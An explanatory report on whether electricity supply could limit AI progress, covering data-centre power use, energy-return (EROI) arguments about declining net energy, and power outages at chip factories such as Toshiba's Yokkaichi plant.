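# Electricity Supply as a Limit on AI Progress

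## The three claims about electricity and AI

The chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that most people now mean by "AI" run on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which are warehouse-sized buildings that draw electricity day and night. Companies have made successive systems more capable partly by giving them more compute, which is the amount of calculation available to train or run them. More compute has so far required more electricity, so a limited electricity supply could limit AI progress. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to guide, considers it plausible that progress will slow or level off before 2030, with an energy bottleneck as one possible reason, but it also considers steady progress and sharp acceleration plausible.

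A "bottleneck in energy" can refer to three different claims. The net-energy claim is that the world will have less usable energy than it has now. The continuity claim is that chip factories and computers need an unbroken supply, which a fragile grid cannot give them. The speed claim is that the power exists or could be built, but AI companies will get it later than they want. People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the others. To see why this is a mistake, one needs to know where the electricity goes and what the units measure.

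### Where the electricity goes

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquires its abilities in training, a long computation that finds patterns in an enormous body of text. Training a leading model takes roughly 10²⁶ calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. To finish in a reasonable time, companies spread the work over hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that each perform trillions of calculations a second. The final training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Companies use many times as much compute on experiments and unreleased models as on final training.

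Once a model has been trained, running it for users is called inference, and this continues for as long as anyone wants answers. A single answer takes very little energy. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, which is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Similarly, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, found in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1 per cent of what data centres already use.

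Simple chat can't account for the boom in AI's energy consumption. Video generation, long chains of "reasoning" and agents that work through tasks on their own can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple chat, and people are using them more. On the IEA's figures, the energy needed for any given task has dropped at least tenfold a year, but total consumption has risen because there are more users and they ask for tasks that use more energy.

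Less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the AI chips. Cooling uses a good part of the rest, and other server components and the network also draw power. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* also lists the equipment between the computers and the outside supply: a grid connection, backup generators, and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries or flywheels that powers the site for seconds or minutes until the generators start.

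The factories that make the chips also need electricity. They run around the clock, taking silicon wafers through a long series of delicate steps. They are often in a different country from the data centres, on a different grid. A power failure at a chip factory in Taiwan might not affect the power supply in Virginia, but a data centre there could open with fewer chips some months later.

### Power, energy and delivery

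Power is a rate and energy is an amount. A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use or production, about what Quartz (2026) gives as the output of a large nuclear plant. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount used over time. A site that draws 1 GW for a full year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh.

All the world's data centres together used 485 TWh in 2025, by the IEA's estimate, and the whole world consumed 28,600 TWh, an IEA figure that Infobae reported in *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). The 1 GW site would therefore add about 1.8 per cent to data-centre use and 0.03 per cent to world consumption. (World generation is somewhat higher than consumption, since power lines lose some electricity on the way and power plants use some themselves, so the share of generation is a little smaller still.)

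Epoch AI expected five data centres of a gigawatt or more to start up in 2026, according to Quartz. The IEA estimates that a traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt site draws as much as 40 to 100 traditional ones. However, "1 GW" may refer to the computing equipment alone. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI by default multiplies that figure by about 1.2 to 1.4 to get the peak draw of the whole facility. A real site also doesn't run at full load for all 8,760 hours of the year.

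The same caution applies to power plants, whose generating capacity is what they can produce at full output. A gigawatt of solar panels yields far less than the 8.76 TWh a year that constant full output would give, because the panels produce nothing at night. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of capacity over the next ten years, up from 5,000 GW in the previous ten. Infobae noted that consumption will not necessarily grow in the same proportion.

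Data-centre developers care most about whether electricity will reach their sites at the hour they need it, which neither capacity nor annual energy measures. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, and the lines and transformers leading to the site must be able to carry the load. Semafor, in *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026), reported that record queues for connection could hold back electricity even where demand and generating capacity both exist. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more than the peak load the local grids can now support, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The IEA does not expect developers to build all of them.

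When data centres draw power can matter as much as where they draw it. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if data centres gave up 0.25 per cent of their annual consumption, by partly shutting down when demand peaks, the American grid would have room for another 76 GW. That 0.25 per cent is what a site uses in about 22 hours at full load. If the estimate is right, that grid is short of power for only a few hours of the year and has plenty of energy over the year as a whole. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be cutting their use at peaks if it were easy.

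### How much AI uses now

Figures for "data centres" include email, banking, video streaming and everything else that runs on a server. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, in Tom's Hardware, gives the newest total as 120 GW of capacity, a figure taken from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published that November. At full load all year, 120 GW would use about 1,050 TWh. Actual use in 2025 was 485 TWh, an average of 55 GW. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the capacity figure is more recent and the industry is growing fast, but data centres clearly draw a good deal less than their rated power.

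The best overall figure for AI alone is about 30 GW at the end of 2025. To get it, Epoch AI added up the maximum rated power of the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overheads. The result is close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 GW). It is a generous estimate of capacity, because it assumes that every chip is running at full power at the same time. Ostrovsky's guide, updated in July 2026, gives only "tens of gigawatts".

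The IEA tracks 93 large purpose-built AI data centres by satellite, and it put their capacity at 17 GW in September 2026, up from under 2 GW two years earlier. Epoch AI's earlier figure of 30 GW counted chips wherever they were, so the IEA's lower figure does not show a decline.

AI's energy consumption is harder to estimate. The research firm Gartner estimated that AI servers used roughly 20 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2025 and would use 31 per cent in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. A fifth of the IEA's 485 TWh is a little under 100 TWh, excluding the electricity used to cool those servers. Running Epoch AI's 30 GW at full load for a year would use 263 TWh, but this must be too high because many of the chips arrived during the year. AI's consumption in 2025 was probably between these two figures,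 and so below 1 per cent of the world's electricity. In the United States, where much of the computing is, Ostrovsky puts the share at a few per cent.

People worry about how fast electricity use is growing. The IEA found that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 17 per cent for all data centres and 3 per cent for world demand. Forecasters expect the rise to continue but disagree on how steep it will be.

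### What each claim predicts

Producing energy takes energy, for example to drill wells, dig coal, and make the steel and silicon in turbines and solar panels. Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source yields divided by the energy used to obtain it. At an EROI of 20, one-twentieth of the yield goes back into production and the rest is available for other uses. At an EROI of 3, a third goes back. According to the net-energy claim, the energy left for the rest of society will decline, and AI development will decline with it. If so, the decline should be worldwide, last for decades, and hurt steelmakers and farmers as much as AI companies. On this view, a rich AI company could outbid other buyers only temporarily, because the economy that supplies its chips and customers would also be shrinking.

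The argument depends heavily on that last step, from less energy to less AI. An industry that uses under 1 per cent of the world's electricity could in principle keep growing while the total fell, if it outbid other buyers. To support the step, one has to show that the decline would damage the chip factories, supply chains or investment that AI depends on.

Rising electricity use is evidence against the claim that the decline has already begun, but it doesn't refute it. Consumption figures don't show how much of the energy was used to obtain more energy. Electricity is also only part of the energy supply, and in 2025 demand for it grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand (IEA, *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*).

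The continuity claim concerns interruptions, which barely show up in annual energy totals. If the 1 GW site loses power for an hour, it misses 1 GWh, about 0.01 per cent of its year's energy. Any serious damage is to work in progress. A training run has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and a chip factory may have to scrap wafers that were halfway through a process. If the continuity claim is right, AI companies and chipmakers should suffer heavy losses where the grid is unreliable, or avoid those places, however much energy the country has. The claim is much weaker if batteries, generators and checkpoints absorb most disturbances at a tolerable cost. AI sites are also hard to supply because their demand can change abruptly. The IEA describes repeated swings in server load of more than half of rated capacity within a second, and operators are adding batteries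 to smooth them.

The speed claim concerns time to power, the time between choosing a site and having electricity for its computers. Companies can turn empty land into a working AI data centre in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but a new transmission line in an advanced economy can take four to eight years, according to the IEA. If the claim is right, there should be queues for grid connections, high prices for anything that delivers power quickly, and data centres in unusual places that have a spare connection. Compute should keep growing, but more slowly than companies want.

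The usual reply is that money will solve the problem. Ostrovsky argues that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. This is a good answer to the speed claim as long as somebody has turbines, batteries or a grid connection to sell, but it doesn't address the net-energy claim. A data centre can also be late for reasons other than electricity. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) sets out the IEA's list of bottlenecks, which includes memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips together, as well as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines.

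A country can have ample energy and still have a four-year wait for a grid connection. More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting to connect to the world's grids, according to an IEA report cited by Infobae, which is good evidence that connection is slow. But the queue includes power plants and storage as well as large users of electricity. Developers are asking to build generation faster than grids can connect it, which would be surprising if energy were running out. Similarly, a fault on one line can start a blackout while power plants elsewhere stand idle, and a grid that never fails may still have no room for another gigawatt.

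The claims can interact. A company that won't wait for the grid may generate its own power on site, but it then has to provide its own reserves. The IEA estimates that reliable on-site gas power needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the load. A society with declining net energy might also neglect its grid and have more blackouts, but blackouts have many other causes, so their number does not measure net energy.

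The evidence on the net-energy claim is mostly theory and estimates of energy returns. The evidence on the continuity claim comes from incident reports from chip factories, operating records from data centres and official investigations of blackouts. The speed claim rests on forecasts of power shortages, construction records, cost models of ways to avoid relying on the grid, and models of AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability) in which power is one of several limits.

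## The theoretical argument that declining energy would halt AI

In July 2025 a newcomer to LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI, asked how likely it was that declining energy would delay or end AI development. In *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, the newcomer observed that forecasts of AI progress seem to ignore energy, particularly oil. Data centres run on energy, and the companies that mine, ship and process the materials for them burn oil.

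The post described three camps. The first expects civilisation to fall back inevitably to a pre-industrial standard of living once oil with a high energy return runs out. The second sees no reason to worry, because oil companies don't care about energy returns and earlier predictions of peak oil were wrong. The third thinks the end of oil may force societies to simplify some things while they build renewables and nuclear power early. The newcomer gave no probabilities for any of these outcomes. One commenter thought all three positions were wrong or irrelevant as stated, arguing that collapse is obviously not inevitable, that oil companies obviously do care about energy returns, and that any number of things "may" happen.

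Two writers had already made the case at greater length. *Will Artificial Intelligence destroy us?*, by Alice Friedemann, a retired software designer who writes books on energy depletion, appeared on her website Energy Skeptic. It argues that robots and computers need fossil fuels at every stage of their manufacture, so AI could not build or repair itself once those fuels became scarce. Much of the essay makes a separate argument, that software can never be intelligent. *The great energy descent (short version)* (2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, summarises three long posts. It gives a probability above 85 per cent to a decline in available energy over the coming decades. It suggests that this might prevent advanced AI, and counts that as a possible benefit because it would remove one way for humanity to destroy itself.

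Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Fossil fuels are finite and companies extract the easiest deposits first, so each further unit takes more energy to obtain.
2. As energy production takes a larger share of its own output, the energy left for everything else shrinks, slowly at first and then fast.
3. Renewables and nuclear power can't fill the gap in time, because building them takes metals, trucks and high-temperature heat that still depend on fossil fuels.
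4. Economic output depends on energy, so a long decline in energy means a long recession and perhaps a financial crash.
5. AI depends on chip factories, long supply chains and patient investors, and would lose them in such a recession.

The argument has its academic roots in the work of Charles Hall, who argues in *EROI of different fuels and the implications for society* that a falling energy return on the main fuels has a large impact on economies. Other researchers who study energy returns share his concern. In *Emerging consensus on net energy paves the way* (2024), Delannoy, Auzanneau, Andrieu and 19 other researchers complain that most models of the energy transition overlook both the declining quality of fossil deposits and the energy the transition itself will take.

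### How a falling energy return reduces net energy

The second premise is arithmetic. If a source yields a gross amount E and its EROI (energy obtained divided by energy spent) is R, producing that energy took E/R. What remains is

E − E/R = E × (1 − 1/R),

so the net share is 1 − 1/R.

| EROI | Share spent on producing energy | Net share | Gross output needed for 100 units net |
|---|---|---|---|
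| 20 | 5% | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 200 |

When energy return on investment (EROI) falls from 20 to 19, the share of gross energy output left for society to use drops by about a quarter of a percentage point. A fall from 5 to 4 reduces it by five points, and a fall from 3 to 2 by almost seventeen. Researchers call this steep decline at low EROIs the net energy cliff, and *What Do EROIs Measure?* (Norway and Cavalié, 2026) places its edge at an EROI of about 10 to 15.

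The formula gives net energy as a share of gross production, but societies depend on the total amount. If EROI fell from 20 to 5 while gross production doubled, net energy would still rise by about 68 per cent. A falling EROI therefore reduces net energy only if gross production doesn't grow fast enough to compensate, so the argument also needs its claims about peak oil and slow replacement.

*The great energy descent part 1* cites estimates that oil production uses 15 per cent of the energy it yields today and will use closer to 50 per cent in 2050. For natural gas, the share rises from 6 to 24 per cent. Oil's EROI would therefore fall from 6.7 to 2, and gas's from about 17 to about 4. Gross oil output is expected to stay level until 2030 and then fall. Even if it stayed level until 2050, net output would drop by two-fifths.

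The forecast decline to 2050 would be a sharp break with the record, even allowing for gaps in the data. In *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024) estimated that the EROI of the world's fossil fuels, as delivered to users, fell from about 9.6 in 1971 to 8.5 in 2020. That lowered the net share by 1.3 percentage points in half a century. Their figures leave out the energy that went into the industry's capital equipment, such as rigs and pipelines, so they may miss some of the extra effort that poorer deposits require.

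The decline might still come, since the curve is flat before it is steep, but the models can't predict when it will start, which is an empirical question. *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy* (2025) projects the EROI of oil to 2100 but claims only to represent the qualitative behaviour, because strict quantitative accuracy is hard to guarantee. Theory of this kind can show that a society with low returns is fragile and that gross production figures would hide the early stages of a decline.

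### Why published estimates disagree

Whether the world is near the net energy cliff depends heavily on which stages of fuel supply the calculation includes. Eos, a science news magazine, reported on a study that estimated fossil fuels return 6 units of energy for each unit invested, compared with 30 in earlier estimates. The study counted the energy used in refineries, pipelines and tankers as well as at the well.

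Clemson University's *Energy return on investment (EROI) harmonization*, the web page of a project that made published estimates comparable, gives the energy needed to refine and deliver oil as 11.5 per cent of the fuel's own energy content. Even oil that took no energy to extract would therefore have an EROI of no more than 9 at the petrol station. If the well has an EROI of 30, extraction adds 3.3 per cent, which brings the total energy used to 14.8 per cent and the EROI at the pump to 6.7. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2022), an article on the same research, gives an average EROI of around 4.2 for oil, with no conventional liquid fuel above 10.

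How a formula treats the energy a producer uses on its own site matters as much. Take an oil field that produces 100 units, burns 20 of them to run its pumps, and uses equipment that took 5 units to make. Norway and Cavalié compare three formulas in common use, which would give this field an EROI of 4, 3.2 or 16. The first counts all 100 units as output and 25 as investment. The second also counts 25 as investment, but counts only the 80 units that leave the site as output. The third treats the 20 units as lost production and divides 80 by 5. Norway and Cavalié argue that only the third measures what society gains. It gives American oil and gas in 2007 an EROI of 15 to 24, compared with about 11 under the standard formula, and Chinese coal 85 to 220, compared with 25 to 35. They warn that the choice of formula could put the same energy system on either side of the cliff. However, the field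 in the example leaves society with 75 units under all three formulas, so part of the apparent distance from the cliff comes from the choice of formula. Both the standard formula and the one they favor show returns declining over time in the United States and China.

Comparing fossil fuels with solar and wind is also difficult because a petrol engine wastes most of the energy in its fuel and an electric motor wastes little. Aramendia and colleagues therefore calculated EROI for "useful" energy, which is the motion, heat or light that people get. Fossil fuels had an EROI of 8.5 on delivery but only 3.5 for useful energy, which implies that users turned about 41 per cent of the delivered energy into something useful. A renewable source needs an EROI of only about 4.6 on delivery to provide the same net useful energy. Most published figures for solar are well above that, and those for wind are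 higher still.

However, solar panels don't supply power at night. In *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, Beck (2026) included the energy needed to make supply reliable when calculating the energy return of a Central European mix of 80 per cent wind and 20 per cent solar. The return fell as the required backup increased.

| Source of energy | Where the calculation stops | EROI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
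| Oil | fuel delivered | about 4.2 | Byline Times |
| Oil products | useful energy | 2.0 | Aramendia and colleagues |
| Natural gas | fuel delivered | 10.7 | Aramendia and colleagues |
| Natural gas | useful energy | 9.5 | Aramendia and colleagues |
| Solar, Central Europe | installed panels | 15–25 | Beck |
| Wind and solar fleet | no storage or backup | 10.7–16.0 | Beck |
| Same fleet | with seasonal hydrogen storage | 3.4–7.7 | Beck |
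| Same fleet | with 24 hours of batteries | 0.7–2.3 | Beck |
| Same fleet | with pipeline gas as backup | 1.2–2.6 | Beck |

Recent separate figures for wind are harder to tabulate, but every estimate that Aramendia and colleagues compared was above 10.6, the level at which wind would match natural gas. Estimates for wind also vary with the method used. *System Energy Assessment (SEA), Defining a Standard Measure of EROI* (2011) describes a review of 114 earlier estimates for wind turbines, in which studies that added up individual processes averaged 24 and studies that used economy-wide tables averaged 12.

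Beck's results are the best recent support for the view that wind and solar can't simply take over from fossil fuels, and he thinks his assumptions favour them. But he describes his cases as benchmarks with prescribed amounts of storage, and nobody proposes backing up a whole continent with a day's worth of batteries. His gas figures are low partly because he counts fuel consumption as an energy cost, which EROI figures for gas usually don't. Aramendia and colleagues took storage needs and wasted output from actual transition scenarios for Europe and the United States, and still found that renewables did better than fossil fuels on average. Beck himself concludes that a reliable low-carbon grid needs firm generation, meaning plants that can run in any weather. If he is right, planners who rely on wind and solar alone will have trouble, but industrial society need not end.

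We also can't predict the fate of civilisation by comparing such numbers with a minimum. Beck cites earlier studies that say a modern industrial society needs an EROI of 7 to 10. Yet in 2020 the world ran mostly on fossil fuels with an EROI of 3.5 at the useful stage. A minimum is therefore meaningful only for EROIs calculated at the same boundary. Norway and Cavalié call estimates of the minimum speculative.

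### Whether other sources can replace fossil fuels in time

Most of the replies address the premise that replacement will fail. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that oil is mainly a transport fuel and generates very little of the world's electricity, so coal and gas matter more for powering data centres. This rebuts the idea that data centres will lose power when oil runs out, but the trucks, ships and mining machines that supply their transformers, solar panels and chips still burn oil. *The great energy descent part 1* points out that electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that final users consume.

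The standard economic reply is that scarcity raises prices, and high prices lead people to look for substitutes. The energy-descent author accepts this up to a point, but argues that prices can't rise forever because buyers run out of money, and cites studies in which a recession follows when energy spending reaches about 10 per cent of GDP. On this view, expensive energy destroys the investment that would have replaced it. The author also cites a cost of $173 trillion for the transition, about twice world GDP. Spread over three decades, that is under 7 per cent of one year's GDP annually, and the world would have to spend a good part of it on energy supply anyway. David Denkenberger, who co-founded a charity that prepares for food catastrophes and who reviewed the posts, thinks the incentive to scale up a technology will be enormous once it is on sale. The author expects investment to fall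 short. They disagree about how fast the transition can happen, which EROI figures don't settle.

Solar power is growing fast enough to make the pessimistic view harder to hold than it was in 2022. According to the LessWrong commenter, the world added 632 GW of generating capacity in the year before the exchange. Only 47 GW of that was non-renewable, and about three-quarters of the rest, or roughly 440 GW, was solar. Even at Central European yields of about 1.1 megawatt-hours a year per kilowatt of panels, the new solar capacity would generate about 480 TWh a year, all of it in daylight. That is nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

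One counterargument is that manufacturers of all this equipment still burn fossil fuels. Common Dreams' *Renewable Energy Will Not Support Economic Growth* (2015) correctly adds that a faster transition takes more energy up front. Beck cites the research institute Fraunhofer ISE for an energy payback time of about one year, meaning that a panel returns the energy used to make it in its first year. A fleet of such panels that grows by 30 per cent a year would then use about 30 per cent of its own output to build the additions. That is a large share, but this use of energy ends when the fleet stops growing, and a panel lasts 25 to 30 years. One commenter on the energy-descent post called it an energy loan. Fabre's *Evolution of EROIs of Electricity Until 2050* argues, however, that the next generation of panels will take more energy to make if renewables have lower energy returns than the fossil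 fuels they replace in factories and mines.

Friedemann goes further and treats the dependence as permanent. She argues that heavy trucks, trains and ships can run only on diesel, that no commercial process makes iron, glass or silicon chips without heat from fossil fuels, and that the grid can't keep running without natural gas. Some of these three claims have held up better than others.

Freight is the weakest part of the argument. When a commenter pointed out that Volvo was already selling electric trucks with a range of 300 to 400 kilometres, the energy-descent author conceded the point and became more optimistic about electric trucks, but doubted they could replace the existing fleet quickly. Oil also performs worst in road transport. Aramendia and colleagues put the useful-stage EROI of fossil fuels on the road at 1.6, so electricity from a source with an EROI of only 2.4 would give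 the same useful return.

Fossil fuels are harder to replace as a source of high-temperature heat. Steelmakers had pilot plants running on hydrogen when the energy-descent author and the commenter argued about it, but a smelter lasts 20 to 50 years and few owners scrap one early. Burning fossil fuels for heat also wastes much less energy than burning them in vehicles, so electricity has less of an advantage for heat.

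Her claim about gas and the grid has the most support, at least for the near future. The optimistic LessWrong commenter agreed that a grid running entirely on renewables would still be unrealistically hard and expensive without plenty of hydroelectric or geothermal power, and Beck's figures also support this. This evidence doesn't show that gas is about to run short.

Evidence from 2025 is consistent with the world adding new energy sources much faster than it is giving up old ones. Global greenhouse gas emissions reached a record that year, according to a Climate TRACE report cited in the World Economic Forum's *Energy Transition Index 2026* (2026). *Are renewables the answer?*, an essay from the University of Utah, describes the same pattern over a longer history, in which coal use recovered after oil and gas arrived and new sources mostly added to the old ones. So Friedemann and the energy-descent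 author are right that industry remains dependent on fossil fuels. But BusinessGreen reported in March 2026 that emissions from China's energy and industry fell by 0.3 per cent in 2025, during a solar boom. China claims enough factory capacity to make about 1,000 GW of solar panels a year, so if building renewables required ever more fossil fuel, one would expect to see it there. Such a small fall in a single year could have other causes, but it is not what Friedemann's argument predicts.

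Some of the pessimistic statistics also measure the wrong thing. The energy-descent posts cite a Finnish estimate that replacing fossil fuels would take 221,594 new power stations, when the world had 46,423 in 2018. But the same source equates 213 average solar farms with one coal station, so the number is large mostly because solar farms are small. The posts' author also wrote that making a battery takes a hundred times the energy it can store at once, but as a commenter replied, people charge a battery far more than a hundred times.

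### The Limits to Growth and Herrington's comparison

The newcomer in the LessWrong exchange eventually named the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* as the source of the worry. The report used a computer model of population, industry, resources and pollution to explore how growth might end. In some of its scenarios, living standards collapse around the middle of this century. The newcomer believed that Gaya Herrington had confirmed this prediction.

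Herrington's 2020 paper compared the model's scenarios with what had happened. For each scenario, she measured the average gap between the model's curves and the data, scaled so that different quantities could be compared together. The two scenarios that fitted best were BAU2, which continues business as usual and ends in collapse, and CT, which assumes a great deal of new technology and does not end in collapse. SW, in which societies deliberately stabilise, fitted worst.

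The LessWrong commenter who had defended renewables objected that this procedure gives carbon dioxide pollution and education spending equal weight, although they differ greatly in relevance. Most of the scenarios have also stayed close together so far, often within the uncertainty of the data. The two that fit best lead to opposite outcomes, so a good match with past data doesn't show which outcome to expect. Herrington's comparison can establish that the world hasn't followed the path of deliberate stabilisation, but it can't confirm a collapse, because none of the data covers one.

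The commenter's more basic complaint was that the model lets people use non-renewable resources more efficiently but never replace them with renewable ones. Prices in the model also don't change what people buy. An economy that can only run down a fixed stock must eventually stop growing, so that result follows from the assumptions without running the model. The commenter thought this simplification was reasonable in 1972 but a denial of physical reality in the 2020s. Delannoy and colleagues make the opposite complaint about mainstream transition models, which they say ignore the energy used to produce energy. The two complaints could both be correct, in which case neither kind of model is a good guide to when net energy will peak.

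### Whether AI would lose its energy early or late

The least developed part of the argument is the step from a decline in net energy to a halt in AI. The energy-descent author agreed with a commenter that AI uses little energy, and expects the damage to come instead from a breakdown in the capacity to invest.

If prices decide who gets electricity, AI should be among the last users to go without. If power became 10 cents per kilowatt-hour more expensive, a 1 GW data centre running all year would pay an extra $876 million. A company that has filled the building with chips can probably afford that, given Ostrovsky's point that energy costs little compared with hardware. A fertiliser plant or an aluminium smelter facing the same increase would close. But governments might choose differently, because in a shortage that voters notice, a minister could disconnect one data centre more easily than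 several hundred thousand homes.

Investment could fail much sooner than the electricity supply. AI companies are building for revenue they expect years from now, and in a long recession lenders would doubt that it would arrive. Existing data centres could keep running while orders for new ones stopped, so people would still have AI systems but progress would slow. Chip production is vulnerable for a similar reason, since no AI company can pay by itself for all the mines, chemical works and shipping lines that supply a chip factory.

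This version of the argument is coherent, but it depends on a recession harming AI, and declining energy is only one possible cause of a recession. A financial crisis would have the same effect on AI even if energy were plentiful. The timing is also vague. The energy-descent author expects oil production to decline before 2040 and total energy to decline over "the coming decades". Even if that is right, AI companies might have ten or fifteen years of growth first.

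In July 2025, someone submitted a question about the argument to Metaculus, a site where people estimate probabilities and are scored for accuracy. It asked for the probability that declining net energy would slow or stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2040. *What is the probability AGI development will be slowed or stopped* (2025) entered review on 16 July and had no forecasts at that stage, because a moderator had to approve it before anyone could predict. An earlier question, *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024), drew 19 forecasters, but it assumes that AGI will arrive. The net-energy question would be difficult to settle, because whoever judged it in 2040 would need an agreed measure of the world's net energy and would have to separate its effect on AI from the effects of chip shortages, regulation and ordinary recessions.

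## Incident reports from chip factories

Chip factories are a likely place for unsteady power to limit AI, if it does so anywhere. An interruption of a fraction of a second can ruin weeks of work, and production of a half-made chip can't restart from a checkpoint as a training run can.

### Why a brief interruption costs so much

A chip starts out as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines deposit layers of material on the wafer, print patterns on them with light and etch away the parts that aren't needed, over and over. A consultant quoted in Business Today's *Why chip fabs can’t afford to stop* puts the total at up to 1,000 steps over several months. Friedemann, whose wider argument about fossil fuels appeared in the previous section, has also written an essay on chip factories, which gives eight to 12 weeks for flash memory, the chips that store data in phones and servers. (It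 also mentions a "30-hour batch", which can only be a part of the process.)

A chip factory starts new wafers every day, so if its process takes ten weeks, it holds about ten weeks of output at various stages of completion. An outage is most likely to ruin the wafers inside machines when the power fails, since an etch that stops halfway leaves a layer of the wrong depth, with many other layers already underneath it. Wafers waiting between steps are more likely to survive, unless the fans that keep dust out of the air also stop. When power returns, engineers have to restart the machines and check that they still work precisely. Customers may not notice the loss for weeks, even after the factory is running again, because many of the ruined wafers were weeks from completion.

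A brief voltage dip can disrupt a chip factory even without a complete loss of power. When lightning strikes a transmission line, the voltage can sag over a wide area until protective equipment isolates the fault. A dip of 0.07 seconds, about four cycles of a 60-hertz supply, makes lamps flicker but may shut down a chip factory's controllers and motor drives.

### Friedemann's argument about chips and the grid

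Friedemann argues from this sensitivity that chip factories and the grid depend on each other. The factories need steady power, and the grid needs microprocessors to run its controls, increasingly so as utilities install "smart" equipment. Fossil fuels now smooth out the power supply. Without them, she expects power to become intermittent, and chip factories can't operate through rolling blackouts, which are planned cuts that move from district to district. Chip production would stop, and then so would everything that depends on chips, including the grid.

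Chip factories and the grid depend on each other, but a factory stops as soon as its power fails, while a substation keeps working when a chip factory closes because its chips are already installed. The grid needs new chips only for repairs and expansion, and it can buy them from factories on several separate grids. As evidence of the grid's dependence, Friedemann cites an estimate that microprocessors controlled about 10 per cent of American electricity demand, but this describes customers' equipment rather than the grid's own. The mutual dependence could make a long, widespread collapse harder to recover from, but it isn't a reason to expect one.

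Her point about rolling blackouts has better support. Japan introduced them after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and according to a report she cites, a three-hour cut could stop a production line for about a week. So a factory that lost power once a week might produce almost nothing. But a utility can exempt particular customers, and a factory can generate its own power.

Friedemann thinks generating power on site costs too much, at $100 million to $400 million for a plant big enough to run a 60-megawatt factory. She also cites Hewlett-Packard's estimate that a 15-minute outage at one factory cost $30 million. On those figures, the power plant would pay for itself after four to 14 outages if its electricity cost about the same as the grid's. Few chipmakers would buy one if they expected an outage every decade, but many would if they expected one every year. Her survey showing that only three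 of 48 companies had backup power comes from a 2005 book, so it is weak evidence about factories today. In any case, companies with a reliable grid have little reason to buy more backup power.

Some of her examples are weaker than they look. Two of the six she dates, the 2011 floods in Thailand and a 2013 fire at a Hynix memory factory in China, had nothing to do with electricity. The fire was followed by a 35 per cent rise in the price of DRAM, the working memory of computers. She reports that some analysts feared a 2007 power cut at Samsung's Kiheung plant would lose up to a month's flash output, but the Reuters story she cites is headlined "Samsung chip lines fully working". She also says Japan's 2011 earthquake took out nearly 70 per cent of the world's supply of silicon wafers. According to New Electronics' *One year on*, supply of the largest wafers was close to normal by the end of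 May, and stocks were enough to cover a month of lost production.

### Three outages at flash memory factories

Outages at Toshiba, Samsung and Western Digital left better records. All three hit flash memory.

| Factory | Interruption | Reported loss | Recovery of equipment | Share of a year's world flash output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba, Yokkaichi, 2010 | 0.07 seconds | 20% of Toshiba's shipments for two months (forecast) | about 58 hours | about 1.3% |
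| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, 2018 | about 30 minutes | up to 60,000 wafers | — | about 0.3% |
| Toshiba and Western Digital, Yokkaichi, 2019 | 13 minutes | 6 exabytes for Western Digital, perhaps 9 for Toshiba | over six weeks | about 4% |

Robert Charette, a contributing editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, collected the figures for 2010. The voltage dipped at 05:21 on 8 December, and Toshiba said the plant was running at close to 100 per cent by 15:00 on 10 December. Press reports nevertheless forecast that world flash shipments would be 7.5 per cent lower for two months, a loss of 1.25 per cent of a year's output. A 20 per cent cut over two months is about 12 days of Toshiba's production, five times as long as the stoppage. Most of the expected loss must therefore have come from ruined wafers and slow restarts. That loss is still far less than the eight to 12 weeks of work in the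 factory, so Friedemann exaggerates when she suggests an outage can destroy the entire batch. Contract prices for the main type of flash rose 3 to 11 per cent in the first half of December, according to TrendForce's *1H’Dec. mainstream MLC NAND Flash contract price rebounded 3-11%* (2010).

The plant had backup power, but Tom's Hardware's *How a .07-second Power Cut Killed Memory Chips* reported that the voltage fell further than the system was designed to handle. Toshiba opened another factory on the site in July 2011 with equipment to compensate for power disturbances, but the 2019 outage affected that factory too. Equipment that keeps a factory running through a voltage dip may not store enough energy for a 13-minute outage.

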